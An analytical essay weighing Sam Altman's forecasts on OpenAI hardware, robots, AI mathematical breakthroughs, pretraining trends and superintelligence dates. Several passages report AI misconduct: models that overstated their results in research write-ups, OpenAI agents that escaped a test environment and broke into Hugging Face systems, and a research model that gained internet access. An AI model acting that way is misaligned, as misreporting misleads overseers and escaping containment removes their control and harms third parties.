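- In July Bloomberg reported that the speaker would have no screen, a battery and parts that move on their own, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*. OpenAI wanted it to feel like a physical form of ChatGPT, wrote Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker*.
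- In August the reports added a doughnut shape and a price of $300 to $400, as Pandey (2026), in *OpenAI's first smart speaker could come with a bizarre doughnut design*, described.

Both main accounts describe a speaker with a camera, so that part is fairly believable. The shape and price could still change before any release.

A speaker without a screen would suit Altman's wish for an interface that melts away, but it fits less well with his phrase "devices that are always with you". A battery lets people carry a speaker from room to room, but few would take a moving, doughnut-shaped one on the train. Glasses would fit the phrase much better, but in February OpenAI was reportedly only considering them. For now, people carry the assistant on their phones, the crowded device Altman was complaining about.

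Altman gave no date for the "special new devices", so a launch in early 2027 would not be late. The launch would help show which of his two remarks about *Her* was right. He was right that the device would bring the film "a lot more" into reality if people with the speaker use their dots in a new way, but if they keep texting their dots, he was right that the hardware was never the point.

### Robots

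Altman's only real forecast about robots at AI Startup School was that "in a few years robots will start to do super useful stuff". He said that the mechanical engineering and the AI for "the cognitive part" had both been difficult but now felt within reach. It is too early to judge this forecast, which is not due until 2028 at the earliest, or his separate guess at Sequoia's event, which was for 2027.

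When the time comes to judge whether robots are "useful", a fair test should count only work they do mostly without a human operator, since Altman named the cognitive part as one of the two obstacles. A robot that folds laundry while a remote worker steers it may be useful to its owner, but it would show progress only in the mechanics. The work should also be something that someone pays for or relies on, because a demonstration can be impressive without being useful.

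OpenAI's own work on robots depends on the integrated model. Altman said the strategy was to get vision, speech and reasoning right first and then "make sure we can connect that to a robot". He also recalled that in its early days the company had a small robotic hand that could barely manage a Rubik's Cube. If a robot needs a single model that sees, talks and reasons at once, the split between GPT-Live-1 and Astra suggests that OpenAI had not finished the first step as of late 2026.

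Altman was expressing a wish when he spoke of giving top subscribers a free humanoid robot. The top ChatGPT plan is now Pro 500, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026 at $500 a month, or $6,000 a year. Its advertised benefits are more usage and a faster version of Astra. Most of what subscribers pay for is computing, so robots would have to become very cheap before OpenAI could give one away with the plan.

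Altman asked whether a million humanoid robots, built "the old fashioned way", could run the whole supply chain, from mining equipment and container ships to foundries, and make more robots. He thought a billion robots would "take a while", and suggested self-copying as a way to shorten the wait. Going from a million to a billion takes about ten doublings, which would take about ten years if the robots could double their number every year, or twenty if they doubled it every two years.

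The idea depends on robots being able to do every job in the chain. If they could do all but one, the supply of new robots would grow only as fast as people could do the remaining job. The idea therefore demands much more of robots than "super useful stuff", a description a robot could meet by doing one job well. Altman gave no date for the million robots and did not say that the plan would work, so it can't be marked right or wrong.

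## AI in science and the path to superintelligence

Altman's hopes for science also depended on compounding. He argued that lasting economic growth comes from new science, given decent institutions. Each discovery gives people better tools and more wealth for making the next one, so a permanent rise in the rate of discovery would matter more every year. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about one and a half times as large after 20 years, but at 4% it is more than twice as large.

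To get there, he said, AI needed the little science that remained, a vast amount of infrastructure, and people to put the technology to use. The argument depends on AI making discoveries and on those discoveries changing how people live. By December 2026 AI was making major discoveries in mathematics, but there was little sign yet that AI's discoveries were changing how people lived.

### The mathematics of 2026

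On 20 May 2026 an internal OpenAI model answered a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős had asked in 1946: if you place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks towards zero as n grows. OpenAI (2026) reported that the model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. Because δ does not shrink as n grows, the conjecture is false. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics.

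On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372, out of about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI presented 63% as full solutions. For 42% it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for mathematics at this level. They put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

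The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which dates from 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that choosing a value for one fixes the value of the other. It states that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once from those in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Many results about approximation depended on the conjecture. For example, one well-known algorithm divides a network in two, cutting at least 87.8% of the largest possible number of links. The proof means that no fast algorithm can guarantee a better percentage unless every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a fast algorithm. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for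 years, said the proof invents a completely new construction.

On 26 October OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of n yes-or-no values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In fact 2^(o(n)) steps are enough, which means the exponent grows more slowly than n. Lance Fortnow (2026) noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation and wrote that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, so the result was not unique to OpenAI's model.

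Six OpenAI papers dated 4 December disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without corners or creases. OpenAI's model found an "exotic" sphere that matches only continuously. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such sphere and that the papers also argue that infinitely many exist. Epoch AI's *The Smooth Four-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture*, written while the problem was still open, noted that most experts believed the conjecture was false.

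These results easily satisfy the forecast in Altman's essay that AI would produce novel insights in 2026. He meant more than mathematics when he spoke of AI for science.

### Laboratories, growth and health

The best evidence from laboratory science is much weaker. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine announced that it had given rentosertib, a drug it created with generative AI to treat a progressive lung disease, to the first patient in a new trial. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the trial is due to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks. Its results therefore can't arrive before late 2027. Insilico had also been developing the drug for years before Altman spoke, so it is weak evidence about the models he was describing.

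No one has yet measured an effect of AI discoveries on economic growth or public health. This is unsurprising so soon after the discoveries, and Altman was answering a question about the next 10 to 20 years. He expects biology and medicine to advance a great deal next, but he has acknowledged that experts disagree about how far AI can speed up a field where experiments are slow and data are scarce. Drug trials, for example, have to wait for patients to recover, while a computer can check a proof in minutes or hours.

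The new mathematical ability has already had one practical effect, but it is an expense that makes nobody richer, since companies are replacing encryption that used to be good enough. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in existing encryption. Eight technology companies then moved up their switch to newer encryption to the first half of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026).

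Altman has also made his claim about growth harder to test. In an interview released on 6 December 2026, he said AI would make society far richer by making things cheaper, but that "GDP may go down". GDP adds up what people spend, so it could miss some of the benefit if AI made valuable things almost free. If either a rise or a fall in GDP would fit the forecast, testing it requires another measure chosen in advance, such as years of healthy life.

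### Can AI do AI research?

AI research is the branch of science that matters most for reaching superintelligence, because an AI that could do it well might come up with the remaining ideas itself. OpenAI has already announced that it met its goal of building an AI research intern, and its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Epoch AI tested a central part of that job in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability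 to invent.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that many other tests look more promising because they use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

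That difference also explains much of the gap between these failures and the successes in mathematics. A conjecture is stated precisely and a proof either works or doesn't, so a model can try thousands of approaches and discard the ones that fail. A researcher looking for a better way to train models has to decide which ideas deserve an expensive experiment and whether a small improvement is real. OpenAI has internal models stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, so its own researchers may already do better than Epoch's test suggests. But the results on two questions and one training method are enough to show that a system that can prove famous theorems isn't necessarily a good AI researcher.

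### The same rate of progress

Altman expected five more years of progress at the rate of the previous five. The most striking evidence on pace since then comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Researchers measure how well it has learned with the loss, the average of

−ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. If a model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, would be 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

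In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

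On this evidence alone, Altman was far too cautious, but AI improved a great deal even during the slow part of the curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The gains in that period came mostly from later stages of training, above all reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from what succeeds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

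Those two scores appear to come from Epoch's general index, on which GPT-6 Astra later reached 166. If so, OpenAI's released models gained 22 points in the year or so between GPT-4o and o3, and 17 in the year and a half after o3. That would be a slowdown, although a point near the top of the index may represent a larger improvement than one lower down.

The bend in the loss curve may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining during those two years. If gw is right, the steep line partly reflects catching up, and extending it to 2030 would be a mistake. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape may come from the way OpenAI measured loss, and OpenAI admits that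 its sample of unseen code is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but thinks it possible.

Progress was also uneven over the previous five years. It sped up on three of Epoch AI's four measures of capability around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Altman's forecast has three and a half years left to run, and so far the rate of progress has held up by most measures. METR's time horizons, which have been doubling about twice as fast as before, seem a better guide than pretraining loss because they are based on tests of finished models on actual work.

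When Altman returned to YC's Startup School in July 2026, he made a much bolder forecast: the next six months, ending in January 2027, would feel like the last two years. That implies progress at four times the earlier speed. If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months, they would have grown about elevenfold in two years. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, they would grow only about threefold in six months. Growing elevenfold in that time would require a doubling time of about 1.75 months. Mathematicians may still feel that he was too cautious. The forecast is about how time will feel, so people in different fields can reasonably judge it differently.

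### The dates for superintelligence

Altman's statements since September 2024 don't all describe the same event, but the dates have moved closer.

| When he said it | What he expected | What the date works out to |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Superintelligence possibly in "a few thousand days" | March 2030 for 2,000 days, June 2038 for 5,000 |
| June 2025 | "Unimaginable super intelligence" in "10 or 20 years" | 2035 to 2045 |
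| September 2025 | AI surpassing human intelligence by 2030 | By 2030 |
| February 2026 | Early versions of superintelligence in a couple of years | About 2028 |
| July 2026 | Humanity already "in the singularity" | July 2026 |
| August 2026, to TIME | An internal system he would call AGI | By the end of 2026 |
| December 2026 | "On the eve of the singularity" | Soon, with no date |

Altman's earliest date for superintelligence was five and a half years away in September 2024 and about two years away in February 2026, so the wait shrank by three and a half years in 17 months. This comparison excludes the Startup School forecast, which isn't about when superintelligence first arrives. Some of the change may reflect a lower standard, since "early versions" of superintelligence are presumably easier to build than the full version.

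Altman's two statements about the singularity move in the opposite direction. In July he placed humanity inside it, and in December on the eve of it. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) defines the singularity as the point where AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it. There is no agreed way to tell when that has happened, so the statements are close to worthless as forecasts, though they convey his mood. The AGI forecast has a firm deadline, but outsiders may not be able to check it, because the system would be internal and Altman would decide whether it qualified.

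Sanders reports that many researchers doubt a fast takeoff is close, because of limits on computing power and energy and the complexity of the real world. AI as Normal Technology presents evidence for this view. If agents still can't do open-ended AI research, the process that is supposed to bring about the singularity has not properly started. That is a good reason to reject July's claim of being "in the singularity". It is a weaker objection to December's claim of being "on the eve", because within a year there may be much better agents than the ones that failed in the summer.

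### Discoveries that humans cannot make

In September 2025 Altman gave a rough test of superintelligence that outsiders can apply. He told the German newspaper Die Welt that within a couple of years it would become "very plausible" for AI to make "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own" (Fortune, 2025). He said this would start to feel to him like something "we could properly call superintelligence".

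There is a strong case that the mathematics of 2026 meets this test. Erdős's question about unit distances had stayed open for almost 80 years, and Noga Alon of Princeton thought it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had considered it. If many able people try to solve a problem for decades and fail, it is natural to say that they couldn't solve it on their own. The number theorist Arul Shankar wrote that the proof showed AI models "capable of having original ingenious ideas". The Unique Games proof contains a construction that was new to a specialist.

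The case against is that mathematicians had not found the unit-distance proof, which doesn't mean they could not have. Algebraic number theorists knew the ideas behind it well but hadn't connected them with points on a plane. Mathematicians had mostly tried to prove Erdős right, and the few who looked for a counterexample would have been unlikely to follow such a tedious route without some hint of success, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The mathematicians who examined the proof were struck by the AI's patience and focus, but people can be patient too, though not often to that degree.

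Some of the other results also built closely on human work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described a dispute over unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of this prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Kim Morrison recounted with delight that one of OpenAI's two routes to an exotic sphere followed a programme Morrison had helped develop.

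The test may be impossible to pass if it is read strictly, because once people understand a proof, someone can always argue that they would have found it eventually. It is more useful to ask what people could have done in practice. By that standard, AI has met the test in mathematics, about a year earlier than Altman suggested, since no mathematical community could have produced the October release in a single year. But the test is too narrow to establish superintelligence in general, since models that prove great theorems still do office work poorly. A chess program plays better than any human without being superintelligent at anything else, and the same caution applies to mathematics, although it is far broader than chess.

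### "Unless something goes hugely wrong"

According to The Singju Post's transcript, Altman attached one condition to his forecast of superintelligence, "unless something goes hugely wrong", but did not explain on stage what might go wrong. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pauses lasted less than a month in total, and the events were nowhere near "hugely wrong", but they give more reason to take Altman's condition literally.

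In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measures. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf but warned that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would therefore encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Labs could also find better training methods while they waited.

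Altman and Brockman went further at the end of the month and called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. A week later, Altman said he was not very confident that "full" recursive self-improvement would go well for people. He called himself a natural-born accelerationist and said he had reached this conclusion with regret. He did not think the limit had to last forever, because he expects people to get smarter too. Self-interest doesn't fully explain the change, because shared limits would hold back OpenAI's rivals but also restrict its own best models.

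Altman said the limit would be meant to ensure that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". An "unimaginable" superintelligence is almost by definition one that people can't understand or predict. If the world adopted his limit and kept it into the 2030s, it could therefore prevent his Startup School forecast from coming true.
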